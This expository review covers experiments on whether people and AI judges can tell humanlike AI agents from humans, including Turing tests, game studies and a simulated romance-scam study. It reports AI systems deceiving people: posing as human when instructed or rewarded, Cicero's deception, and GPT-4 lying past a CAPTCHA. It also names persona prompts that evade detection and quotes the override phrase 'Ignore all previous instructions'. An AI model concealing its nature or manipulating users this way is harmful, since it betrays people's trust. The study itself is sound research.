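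The gap between MaKTO and GPT-4o is easier to interpret, because the same group of people judged both. Ye and colleagues attribute it to GPT-4o's style of speaking and its voting, but do not list the differences. Jargon may be one of them. Experienced players use a lot of it, such as "goldwater" for someone the Seer has cleared, and MaKTO's training included explanations of these terms. Ye and colleagues also tested how the models voted in situations from 51 recorded games. As villagers, the original players voted for a werewolf 76.7% of the time, MaKTO 73.8% and GPT-4o 69.4%. Abstaining probably did not give GPT-4o away. People abstained in 4.8% of votes and GPT-4o in 2.3%, but MaKTO, which was harder to spot, abstained in only 1.5%.

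Most of the human likeness seems to have come from imitating people. A version of the model trained only on the experts' games and other written examples, without the second stage of training, was already hard to spot, with a detection rate of 53.0%. Another system made its decisions by reinforcement learning and used a language model to put them into words. Players recognised it 76.1% of the time, although it won more often than GPT-4o against other models.

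Ye and colleagues say the players had no prior knowledge that AI was present. This can only have been true at the start, because the players had to say who was an AI after every game, and the 14 of them filled at least 150 places, an average of more than ten games each. They were also experts at finding hidden werewolves, but this evidently did not make it easy for them to identify MaKTO as an AI.

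### Pupils against their own doubles

*Detecting AI Impostors* describes a game in which the players' goal was to find the AIs, and they knew how many there were. The researchers ran it at a summer camp for middle-school pupils in the United States. Three pupils chatted under code names on laptops, unable to see one another's screens. Three AI "doubles" joined them, each pretending to be one of the pupils. In each of three rounds, everyone answered an opening question and chatted for 100 seconds, and then the pupils voted. A majority vote removed a player, and the pupils won if they removed all the doubles.

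The doubles ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small language model. For every new message, the model decided whether to reply, then wrote an answer and rewrote it in the style of the pupil it was copying. On the second day, the pupils filled in worksheets about their slang and favourite topics, which the researchers used to make the doubles more convincing. The doubles' messages became more like the pupils' by several measures.

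The pupils voted for an AI 79.3% of the time on the first day and 86.7% on the second. At the start of a game, a pupil faced two people and three doubles, so a random vote would go to an AI 60% of the time. Unlike most judges, each pupil could easily recognise one of the AIs, the double using their own name, and vote for it without knowing anything about the other players. They could also follow the group. The scores therefore probably overstate how well a pupil could identify an unfamiliar AI.

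At first many pupils relied on language, noticing repeated phrases, outdated slang such as "fam", and grammar too good for a children's chat. The doubles also wrote longer messages, averaging about 33 characters against the pupils' nine. Timing helped too, because a double often answered the opening question first and could reply faster than anyone can type. Werewolf players had no such clue because they spoke in turn. But these signs also led some pupils to vote out classmates who spelled and punctuated correctly.

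On the second day, the share of messages that drew on things the doubles could not know rose from 3.0% to 15.4%. One pupil asked what colour the wall was. The pupil also asked how many people were in the chat, and the double answered six, although every pupil knew that only three were human. Messages coordinating the voting rose from 12.6% to 24.4% of the total, while random chatter fell from 37.7% to 9.0%.

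The researchers also asked three language models to label each player from the transcripts. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of real people a model found with the share of its "human" labels that were correct. The best score was 0.684, barely above the 0.651 a model would get by labelling everybody human. *Detecting AI Impostors* compares this with the pupils' 86.7%, but that figure is the share of correct votes, and a pupil only had to name one suspect, while the models had to label every player.

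The pupils still seem to have done better, and they knew things that were not in the transcripts, such as the colour of the wall. But the transcripts held plenty of evidence, since two researchers who read them in full, without a time limit, reached about 92% accuracy. All three models were small, the largest with 27 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence of how well the leading models of late 2026 would do.

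### Players who know and players who do not

Cicero gives the most direct comparison because it played both with people who had not been told about it and with people who knew an AI might be playing. In the first group, one of 82 players voiced a suspicion. In the second, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked players to say who was an AI, and they could identify Cicero reliably. The groups were made up of different people, and only the second had to give an answer, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from knowing and how much from being asked. Either way, the fact that few players in the first group voiced suspicion is poor evidence that Cicero was indistinguishable from a person.

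An AI agent may have less influence than a person even when people do not know it is there. In *Testing the Limits of Large Language Models in Debating Humans* (Flamino, Modi and colleagues, 2024), students debated which diet best balances nutrition and the climate, and learned only afterwards that some of their partners had been AI agents. They changed their opinion on 4 of 134 occasions after talking to an agent, and on 39 of 295 after talking to another person. They also rated the agents as less confident than their human partners. These results do not show that the students suspected anything, because the agents' arguments may have been weaker.

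Players who know that an AI may be present can test for it with questions they would otherwise have no reason to ask, such as what colour the wall is, to check whether an ally is really in the room. These tests require conversation. In Meta's earlier Diplomacy games without messages, players who looked for the agent often could not tell it from the human players, because they could judge it only by its moves.

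## Live questioning: the three-party Turing test

In a live chat, judges can choose what to ask and follow up on a suspicious answer. Jones and Bergen, two researchers at the University of California San Diego, tested how much this helps. Each judge exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, then had to choose which was the person. Their 2025 paper, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, reported two experiments with five-minute chats. The version published in the journal PNAS in May 2026 added a third experiment, with 15-minute chats.

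The same group had earlier run a simpler test, in which each questioner talked to a single partner. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) found that questioners took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, more often than ELIZA (22%) but less often than real people. Machines had done much worse in earlier tests that compared them directly with a person. According to Jones and Bergen, questioners in those tests caught older language models more than 90% of the time.

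For the five-minute experiments, the researchers recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the questioner and four as the human partner. The questioner saw both chats side by side and wrote first in each. Messages could be up to 300 characters long, and the software delayed the AI system's replies according to their length, so that instant answers would not give it away. At the end, questioners made their choice, said how confident they were and gave a reason, but they never learned whether they had been right.

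The experiments produced 1,023 games. A typical chat contained eight messages, so a questioner judged each partner on about four replies.

The AI partners were ELIZA and three language models: GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and LLaMa-3.1-405B. Each language model received the goal of convincing the questioner that it was human, along with the instructions given to the human participants, some recent news, and common knowledge among the participants, such as the current psychology courses. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also received a persona prompt describing a young, fairly introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models.

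### How often questioners chose the machine

The table shows how often questioners picked the AI system as the human.

| AI system | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Both groups, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
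| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | not tested |

When the AI was GPT-4.5 with a persona, questioners picked the real person only 27% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. If the games were independent, the 95% interval for their accuracy is about 22% to 33%, so chance doesn't explain the result.

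GPT-4.5 may simply match questioners' ideas of human writing better than real people do, so this result does not mean that it behaves more like a person than people do.

The undergraduates were better questioners than the Prolific workers. Against LLaMa with a persona, they identified the person in 55% of games, compared with 35% for the Prolific workers. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could draw on what they had in common, such as current slang or places to eat on campus. The students also asked more logic and maths questions, but that doesn't explain the whole difference, because they did better with nearly every kind of question.

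In 1950 Turing predicted that by about the year 2000 an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a forecast, not his criterion for passing. Even without a persona, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa did as well as he had predicted, since questioners correctly identified the person in 64% of games against GPT-4.5 and 62% against LLaMa.

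### Why the persona mattered more than knowledge

The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's rate from 36% to 73% and LLaMa's from 38% to 56%. It changed the models' manner, while their general knowledge and background facts stayed the same. Without a persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA, a program with almost no knowledge.

Bergen said in the statement from UC San Diego that the models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make, not by showing what they knew. He also suggested that they were better at seeming human than at working out what would make them seem human. Nobody yet knows which part of the persona made the models convincing, because the slang, the shyness and the interest in internet culture all came in the same prompt, and the main experiments tested no other persona.

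One objection is that the persona is a gimmick. Jones and Bergen reply that gimmicks alone can't be enough, because a model has to seem more human than at least half of the real people it competes with. Their reply is not entirely convincing, because a model can win on style alone if questioners judge mostly by style. But whether the deception was shallow matters little to someone deciding whether to trust a stranger.

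A malicious actor could easily make a model hide that it is an AI. In *Is This a Bot?*, Wynne tested eight leading models, and all of them concealed that they were AI when the operator told them to. Seven claimed to be human even without that instruction when the task rewarded it. So asking a partner directly whether it is human, as questioners did in 19% of the San Diego games, is not a reliable test.

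### Which questions worked

Questioners made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning, the approach Turing had imagined, in only 12%.

Questioners were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions, such as the common "Ignore all previous instructions". Few tried either approach, and those who did may simply have been better at the game.

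Questions about the weather and about human experiences were among the least useful. Language models have learned from a great deal of text about experiences such as being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so they can easily produce plausible answers about them. Questions about the weather probably helped little because the questioner could not check the answers, unlike the pupil who asked about the colour of the wall.

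When questioners explained their choices, they most often mentioned style (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%). Many cited only a feeling. Questioners were most often right when they cited how a partner handled questions, for instance by always asking one back, or what a partner did not know. Not knowing something that any AI should know was a good sign that the partner was a person. This sign would presumably become less useful if a model were instructed to plead ignorance more often.

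Some questioners' assumptions about AI misled them. Several chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed sarcastic, or because they thought an AI would not be so rude.

Personal questions can still expose a model that refuses to answer them. Antipov (2026), in *Человечество провалило тест Тьюринга. Причём машины оказались умнее судей*, describes a large study by researchers at Harvard, MIT and other institutions. In one part, judges questioned a person and GPT-3.5 Turbo through a phone app and told them apart in all ten conversations. They asked about family, emotions and personal experience, and the model's refusals sometimes gave it away. Typing speed and message length also helped. When the researchers repeated the test using a Llama 3 model without its safeguards, the judges were no longer always right. The first judges may have been detecting the safeguards to a large extent, although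 ten conversations are too few to support a firm conclusion.

### Would better conditions expose the machine?

Jones and Bergen ran the 15-minute experiment to address the objection that five minutes is too short. They recruited 205 people from Prolific and did not let them stop early. The typical chat had 22 messages instead of eight. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 with the same persona. Questioners identified the real person in 41% of games against GPT-5, 44% against LLaMa and 83% against ELIZA.

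In the LLaMa games, the 95% interval for the questioners' accuracy runs from about 36% to 52%, again treating the games as independent. This is consistent with their having done worse than the 50% expected from guessing, or only slightly better.

More time may have helped the Prolific workers a little. They chose LLaMa in 65% of the shorter games and 56% of the longer ones, though that difference could be chance. The undergraduates, who had been the better questioners, did not take part in the longer test, so it's unclear whether another ten minutes would have helped them. Jones and Bergen suggest tests of an hour or more, which would be closer to the length of a real scam.

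The questioners were also ordinary people without training. Their age, knowledge of language models and use of chatbots did not consistently predict their accuracy, so a little more familiarity with AI would probably not have helped. The results are weaker evidence about specialists, because Jones and Bergen did not recruit experts in AI or psychology. Participants also received no feedback, so they had no good way to learn from their mistakes. The classroom game suggests that practice can help, but nobody has repeated the San Diego test with trained questioners.

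The human partners may have made little effort. They were supposed to convince the questioner that they were human, but they got no reward for succeeding and had no character to play. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who used slang. Rahimov and colleagues had the human partner help the judge, but they tested a small language model, so their result does not show whether motivated people could match GPT-4.5.

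This objection is serious if the test is meant to show that a model can match people who are trying their best, but weaker if it is meant to show that a model can pass for a stranger online, because strangers do not usually make an effort to prove they are human.

Text hides a person's voice and face. In *Human or Machine?*, listeners who heard recorded conversations with speech systems were right about 73% of the time, so as of February 2026 people could still recognise many machines by their speech. The listeners could not ask their own questions, so a live version with two partners would be a fairer comparison with the San Diego study.

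A follow-up, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), tested whether a model would struggle in a smaller language and culture. It ran 36 games in Finland and predicted in advance that judges would do better than chance. The judges were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. These results show no sign that using Finnish helped the judges, but the test was small. Without the undecided games, the data fit any true accuracy from about 35% to 68%.

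### People and models judging each other in a group

In the TuringHotel experiment by Di Maio and colleagues, 17 people and 19 AI agents chatted in rooms of four. After each chat, every participant named the others they thought were human. The people were 72% accurate and the AI agents 47%.

The 72% is hard to interpret. Di Maio and colleagues say an answer counted as correct only if it named every human in the room and nobody else, which guessing would achieve one time in eight. But their other figures better fit the share of individual participants labelled correctly. People found 66% of the other humans, and half of those they called human were AI agents, so they mistook as many agents for humans as they found humans. If we add the humans they missed, their mistakes equal the number of humans to find.

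If the 72% is a share of single labels, then 28% of those being judged were human, and a participant who called everyone an AI would also have scored 72%. Participants still showed some skill, because on this reading they called 66% of the humans human but only about a quarter of the AI agents.

The agents had some obvious faults. They sent far more messages than people did, wrote more than three times as many words per message (people averaged 5.3), and made about half as many spelling mistakes. The model whose spelling was closest to people's was also the hardest for them to identify, though with only four models this could be a coincidence. All four were fairly small (the largest had about 20 billion parameters), so the experiment doesn't show how a leading model with a good persona would do in a group.

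### AI models as judges of conversation

The AI agents in the TuringHotel called others human too often. Several of the nine models that judged recorded speech in *Human or Machine?* had the same bias and classed most conversations as human. The nine were right 45% of the time on average, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 63% of the time. Rathi and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, reading transcripts, were less accurate than the people who had held the conversations.

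Letting models ask their own questions does not seem to solve this problem. In a study published in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports*, researchers at Paris Cité University had seven chatbots, including GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ask an unknown partner up to ten questions. The chatbots identified only three AI participants in 98 tests, according to Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*.

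Müller (2026), in *KI scheitert am umgekehrten Turing-Test*, gives the figure as three out of 238, but that total includes tests with people. Twenty members of the research group took part. If seven chatbots each questioned all 20, that would account for 140 tests, leaving 98.

Some AI participants had only a brief instruction to seem human and not reveal what they were. The chatbots caught 6.1% of these, which matches three out of 49. They caught none of those with detailed instructions to keep a consistent personality, give short and varied answers and make occasional small mistakes.

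A bias towards answering "human" would not fully explain the low score. The chatbots also estimated how likely each partner was to be human, and their estimates averaged 88% for AI participants and 78% for real people. Making them more suspicious would therefore not have solved the problem. The chatbots asked mostly about feelings, memories and behaviour, and based their verdicts on whether the personality and emotions seemed genuine. Similar questions had worked badly for the human questioners in San Diego. The 20 people all belonged to the research group, so they may not have written like ordinary chat partners.

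Newer models do better when they can compare two conversations. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) showed various systems 557 pairs of transcripts from the San Diego experiments and asked which conversation in each pair was between two people. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time and GPT-5.5 76%, while the original questioners had been right in 55% of these pairs. GPTZero, a commercial detector, reached 89%. The forced choice may partly explain why these models did so much better than the chatbots in Paris.

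The persona prompt misled the language models much as it had misled people:

| Judge | Accuracy against models without a persona | Accuracy against models with a persona |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% |
| Original questioners | 69% | 40% |

GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed. It measures statistical patterns, such as how predictable each word is from the words before it, and a model playing a shy student apparently still leaves those patterns. But GPTZero was right only 59% of the time about ELIZA, whose rule-based sentences leave different patterns, while both language models recognised ELIZA every time. Hager and colleagues propose combining the two approaches.

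GPTZero also did worse when it had to classify one conversation at a time, with 77% accuracy. This is closer to the situation of someone who meets a stranger online and has no second conversation for comparison. All the best judges were newer than the models they were judging. Hager and colleagues note that these judges may have been trained on text by those models, so they could do worse against a model released after them.

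## The argument that humanlike agents will be used to deceive people

Many researchers expect malicious actors to use humanlike agents to take people's money or sway their votes. Their argument has five steps:

1. In some settings, people cannot tell an AI agent from a person.
2. They therefore give the agent trust that they reserve for people.
3. An agent can exploit that trust cheaply and many times over.
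4. Malicious actors can get such agents.
5. Existing defences will not stop them.

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) condenses much of this into two trends: AI is becoming harder to distinguish from people online, and cheaper and easier to obtain. It also explains that deception has not already made the internet unusable because attackers have depended on human labour, which has limited the number and quality of their attacks. An agent that does the same work would remove that limit.

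### What evidence each step needs

Turing-style tests provide evidence only about the first step of the argument, and only for the settings they cover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, cites a study in which people took GPT-4o for human 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation. GPT-4o did far worse in the San Diego experiments, where it had no persona prompt and questioners could compare it with a real person. A test used as evidence about fraud should resemble the victim's situation, which usually involves a single conversation partner and no warning.

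People can fail to notice an agent and still not trust it. *Limits of Large Language Models in Debating Humans* (2024), an earlier paper on the students' diet debates, provides some evidence of this. Only 14 players, or 27%, spotted an agent during their conversations, yet agents received 31 of the 42 nominations for least believable player. To show that people give an agent the trust they reserve for humans, an experimenter would have to let the same agent talk to some people who think it is human and others who know it is an agent, then compare what the two groups are willing to do.

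*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two sources of trust: the emotional bond that a companion AI builds over a long time, and people's trust in an institution such as a bank, which an agent can draw on in a brief exchange. A five-minute experiment might capture the institutional trust but not the emotional bond.

Whether an agent can exploit trust cheaply depends on how its costs and success rate over a whole scheme compare with those of people doing the same work. It is easier to establish that people can get the tools. Bengio and colleagues report that many tools for making fake content are free or cheap, need no technical expertise and allow anonymous use. Some developers also publish their trained models, known as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run beyond the developer's control.

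The claim about defences is the hardest to prove, because attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. Adler and colleagues consider CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to let only people through), fees, detectors of AI-generated content, selfie checks and phone numbers. They conclude that such measures often fail against capable AI, exclude some people or invade users' privacy. Park and colleagues recount how GPT-4 got past a CAPTCHA in 2023 by pretending to be a human with impaired vision and persuading a person to solve it.

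Adler and colleagues propose a different defence, a "personhood credential" that proves its holder is a person and reveals nothing else. An issuer would give each person at most one, after a check that takes place partly offline, where AI cannot pass for a person. This would make it hard to run thousands of false accounts, but it would not stop someone with a genuine credential from letting an agent write their messages. It would therefore do less to protect the victim of a single long conversation.

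### How the argument developed

The economic part of the argument dates from before chatbots were convincing. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) describes a trade-off between reaching many people and tailoring an attack to each. Attackers can send a generic phishing message, which tries to trick people into giving up information or money, to huge numbers of people, but very few fall for it. Spear phishing, which draws on facts about the target, works better but takes skilled labour, and automating that labour weakens the trade-off.

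A simple model shows how. An attempt is worth making if

*p* × *v* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance of success, *v* is what the attacker gains from a success and *c* is the cost of the attempt. Suppose a long conversation costs a gang $200 in wages and succeeds one time in 50. It pays only if the victim would lose more than $10,000. Now suppose an agent can hold the conversation for $2 but succeeds half as often. It pays with anyone who would lose more than $200. The figures are invented, but they show that an agent can be easier to spot than a human scammer and still be worth using. They also show how people with little money could become worthwhile targets. The argument therefore doesn't strictly need agents that nobody can recognise.

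Brundage and colleagues expected chatbots to win people's trust through longer dialogues, and perhaps eventually to pose as someone else in a video chat. They also thought attackers who used automation might feel more distant from their victims and so be more willing to do harm. In one of their scenarios, many agents click and browse a website at human speed until real visitors can no longer use it.

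The 2018 report discussed impersonation mostly in terms of copied voices and writing styles. *Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to behaviour. A mimetic model learns from one person's data and simulates what that person would do in new situations. Unlike a typical deepfake, which is a recording made in advance, it can respond to whatever the other party does. Researchers had already built such models of individual chess players, sometimes from fairly small samples of their games.

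McIlroy-Young and colleagues imagine a scammer who uses such a model to pose as a trusted party throughout a long exchange. They also point out that a manipulator could practise on a model of the victim, trying different approaches until one worked. The victim would never interact with that model, so the model would not need to pass for human.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett was more concerned with society than with individual victims. In *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (2023; quoted at length in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*), he called for laws against making counterfeit people and against "passing along" those that others had made. He wanted a watermark like the one that protects most of the world's banknotes, with severe penalties for anyone who disabled it. He argued that counterfeit people would do enormous damage to trust even if everyone could learn to expose them. *How to Build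 Digital Humans?* (2026), a survey of methods for making realistic digital people, raises the similar concern that people may become anxious or even paranoid about whether they are talking to someone real.

Philosophical Disquisitions' *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?* suggests that Dennett's unease came partly from DigiDan, a project in which Anna Strasser and Eric Schwitzgebel made a language model imitate his philosophical writing. Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, calls Dennett's essay alarmist. Watermarking looks like a weaker remedy than Dennett hoped, since Bengio and colleagues report that skilled actors can remove watermarks or fool the software that detects them.

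Some readers of Daily Nous thought Dennett was inconsistent to call a convincing agent counterfeit, because he had long held that a system has beliefs to the extent that treating it as having them helps to predict what it does. Others replied that having beliefs does not make something a person. The argument about misuse does not depend on whether machines have minds, and a society can forbid them to pose as people whatever it concludes about that.

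Park and colleagues added evidence that AI systems learn to deceive in pursuit of other goals, as Cicero did in Diplomacy. A malicious actor may then only need to set the goal, without writing the lies. Park and colleagues discuss three misuses. Fraudsters could tailor scams to individuals and run many at once. People who want to disrupt an election could impersonate officials and send voters false instructions. Terrorist groups could use an AI system to find susceptible people, pose as a sympathetic human and gradually introduce them to more violent ideas. Park and colleagues cite real scams that imitated the voices of relatives and colleagues, but their account of terrorist recruitment mostly describes what an AI system could do.

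By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues could cite many experiments in which AI systems were often at least as persuasive as non-experts. Outside the laboratory, they found documented cases of fraud and political manipulation, but little systematic evidence that AI manipulation was widespread or more effective than manipulation by people. AI companies that investigated influence operations using their models found little sign that people had shared the content widely. Only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was classified as AI-generated.

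Such figures could miss the agents the argument is about, because an agent that everyone takes for a person will not be counted as AI. Fraud victims also often keep quiet out of embarrassment. The lack of evidence is therefore only weak reassurance, though it isn't evidence of hidden harm either.

### What the agent hides

An agent can hide that it is an AI, pose as a specific person or hide its purpose. One scheme may involve all three, but humanlike behaviour helps more with some than with others.

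Humanlike behaviour helps most with hiding that an agent is an AI. An agent only has to pass for a plausible stranger to start a friendship under false pretences or to operate "sockpuppets", false accounts that pose as separate people to make an opinion look popular. Sockpuppets work only if readers count each account as a person.

To pose as a specific person, an agent also needs information about that person. How much it needs probably depends on how well the victim knows the person. An employee who has barely met the head of finance might accept any competent executive, while a close friend would expect shared memories and familiar turns of phrase. A copied voice can make the impersonation much more convincing. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which listeners mistook voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time.

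In January 2024, criminals in Hong Kong used deepfakes to impersonate a company's chief financial officer in a video meeting. The victim lost more than $25 million, according to *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (2026). *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) sorts the cues that make a fraud credible into five groups, and finds all five in this case:

- a familiar face or voice
- signs of authority, such as an executive's title
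- inside knowledge, such as the code name of a project
- other people who seem to be taking part
- accounts or platforms that look genuine

Most of these do not depend on how humanlike an agent's behaviour is. A criminal who has stolen the right email account and knows about a pending payment may need little skill at impersonation.

An agent can hide its purpose while admitting that it is an AI. For example, a shopping assistant might steer customers towards whatever earns its operator the most. Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025), in *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, had language models play both the assistants and the users in eight decision-making scenarios. The malicious assistants adapted their manipulation to the user's weaknesses. A detection method never flagged a harmless assistant but missed many malicious ones. The study shows that knowing an assistant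 is an AI does not reveal whose interests it serves, but its users were simulated, so it gives little evidence of how often real people would be manipulated.

A humanlike manner may help an assistant deceive people even if it never claims to be human. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) describes systems that say "I" and hint at intentions of their own without making that claim. People may then credit the system with more independence than it has and forget that a company set its goals.

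### Would agents add much to the harm?

Fraud and propaganda existed before AI, so a sceptic can fairly ask what agents would add. The usual reply is that they make deception cheaper and extend its reach. Brundage and colleagues note, for instance, that an attacker might no longer need to speak the victim's language. But more use of AI in fraud does not have to mean more fraud. If a gang replaces its paid writers with agents and contacts the same number of people, its victims may be no worse off. To show that agents have increased the harm, researchers would need reliable figures on total losses and AI's part in them, and Bengio and colleagues say such data are scarce.

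Hiding the AI may also add little, because people can be persuaded by a system they know is artificial. Bengio and colleagues report that labelling content as AI-generated has not proved effective at reducing manipulation. This is a good objection where persuasion works through arguments, which people can weigh without knowing who wrote them. It is less convincing where people care who is speaking. A parent who sends money to a daughter in trouble believes that she is real and in trouble. Someone who changes their mind because hundreds of neighbours seem to agree assumes those neighbours exist. Disclosure would remove the basis for both decisions, but it would not protect everyone, because some users become strongly attached to companion apps they know are AI.

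Fraud may also be limited by the difficulty of moving the money rather than by the work of talking to victims. Suppose a gang can talk to 100 people a month but can collect and hide money from only 20 before banks or police intervene. Using agents to hold ten times as many conversations would not let it rob more than 20. It could still save on wages and choose the 20 richest victims, so the total loss might rise even if the number of victims did not.

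Persuasive agents might loosen this limit slightly, because victims often make the transfers themselves. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* describes a technology executive who lost $1.2 million through a fake cryptocurrency platform. The platform had invented market data and customer support, and it disappeared when he tried to withdraw his money. But the thieves still needed somewhere to receive the money. Researchers could use payment records to find out how tight the limit is, but not a Turing-style test.

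Political manipulation does not require anyone to move money, but it does require getting content in front of people, which Bengio and colleagues point out often costs more than producing it. An agent that joins existing conversations avoids some of this cost, though it still needs accounts that the platform accepts and people who choose to reply.

### Good uses and the dispute over publishing

Most researchers who build humanlike agents have harmless uses in mind. Milani and colleagues suggest that agents could test new games by playing as customers would, so that developers can fix obvious bugs before real players see them. They also suggest that agents could take over some of the controls for players with limited mobility. Świechowski and Ślęzak suggest using agents as teachers and cooperative partners. *OdysSim* (2026) proposes using its models, which simulate human behaviour, to study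 social interaction and to test AI agents and dialogue systems.

Few of these uses require fooling anyone. Agents can test a game without anyone watching, and a training partner can be labelled as an AI. The "bot-or-not" laws that Park and colleagues support would require companies to make AI systems clearly distinguishable from people. These laws would still allow most of these uses, though Dennett's proposed ban on making counterfeit people might not. Labelling laws would interfere with some research, such as the Diplomacy games in which Meta did not tell players about Cicero, and criminals would presumably ignore the laws.

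Researchers disagree more about whether to publish the methods. Brundage and colleagues observed that others often reproduce new algorithms within days or weeks. They suggested that researchers in areas of special concern assess the risks before publishing, and sometimes share their work only with selected groups or offer controlled access to it. *OdysSim* takes a milder approach, with a licence aimed at research and a reminder to label the output as synthetic. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) trains game-playing agents to influence what others believe. It acknowledges that the method could in principle train agents to deceive people, but notes that the method works only in games with fixed roles, and calls for research on countering deception. A licence or warning will not stop a malicious actor who already has the method.

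The argument for openness is that defenders need realistic agents to build and test detectors. Świechowski and Ślęzak study both how to make humanlike agents and how to detect them, and suggest that the harder it is to make a humanlike agent for a game, the easier it should be to detect one. If they are right, research on where agents fail to act like people would be especially useful to defenders in complex games.

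Detection research can also help attackers. Milani and colleagues recommend using an automated judge, like the one Devlin and colleagues built, to check whether an agent moves like a person. A developer who wants to deceive people could use such a judge to keep adjusting an agent until the judge classified it as human. Milani and colleagues also propose adding ready-trained humanlike agents to popular game-making software, which would save both honest and dishonest developers the work of training their own.

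A publication helps attackers more when they would find it harder to get the same result without it. Attackers could have found the navigation agent's penalties or a good persona prompt by trial and error, so publishing them probably helped attackers little, while defenders learned that people can be confident even when they are guessing. Releasing a model already trained on large amounts of human behaviour is riskier, because it saves attackers far more work and the developers cannot take it back once others have downloaded it.

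## A simulated romance and investment scam run by chatbots and by people

In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger builds a friendship or romance by text over weeks or months, then persuades the victim to put money into a fake investment, usually in cryptocurrency. The victim sees invented profits and pays in more, until they run out of money or give up. Criminal gangs run many of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, where many of the workers are trafficked and work under threat. Gressel and colleagues cite estimates that criminals have laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years.

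Most of the work in these scams goes into the conversation before anyone mentions an investment. In one division of a scam company in Myanmar, with about 300 staff, 87% worked on finding victims and winning their trust. Gressel and colleagues apply this figure to scam labour in general, although it comes only from that division. Splitting the work between staff seems to be common, since 127 of the 145 insiders they interviewed described systematic handovers. Senior staff take over when it is time to ask for money.

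A language model could plausibly do the trust-building because it happens almost entirely in text, follows written guidance and consists mostly of friendly chat, which is also hard to block. The researchers had a language model write 250 romance-baiting conversations and ran them through three companies' content filters. Meta's filter flagged 98% of a comparison set of tax scams but only 2% of the romance-baiting conversations, and those flags were mistaken. OpenAI's filter flagged 19%, also all by mistake, in one case labelling a friendly joke as harassment. The filters checked one message at a time, and two of the three were designed mainly to catch abusive language, so the test is little evidence of how well software that follows a whole conversation would work.

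### A week of texting with two strangers

Press reports such as Prada's *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (2026) brought the experiment to a general audience. Gressel and colleagues recruited volunteers from a university community and related networks. After a small pilot, 32 people enrolled and 10 withdrew. The remaining 22 came from 12 countries, and most had a degree.

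The researchers told participants that the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, participants exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a person, and the other was an agent built mainly on Claude Sonnet 3.7, a language model from Anthropic, and instructed to deny being an AI. Both followed a similar week-long plan, which the researchers based on real scams but limited to platonic conversation.

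On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment platform. The agent recommended a productivity app that it claimed to have helped improve, and the person recommended a puzzle game. *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026) reports that the researchers made the requests different so that participants would not notice the coincidence.

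An ethics board approved the deception. Participants agreed to have their chats recorded and knew that the researchers could not tell them everything in advance. The researchers screened volunteers for distress and reviewed the chats twice a day. Afterwards they explained the deception and let participants have their data deleted. The researchers report no harm to anyone.

Greenberg writes that the researchers call the human partner an expert in romance scams. In the paper, the human partners are university staff who had six hours of training and did the texting as part of their regular duties. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and would probably do better. Prada's headline is wrong about the comparison because no human scammers took part.

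### Trust, and what people did with it

Participants rated their trust in each partner from 1 to 5. According to Greenberg, the agent averaged 3.78 and the human partners 3.31. If participants trusted the two equally, a gap this large would appear in fewer than one in 100 such experiments. The agent scored clearly higher on emotional trust and on how connected participants felt. Its lead on reliability was smaller and could be due to chance.

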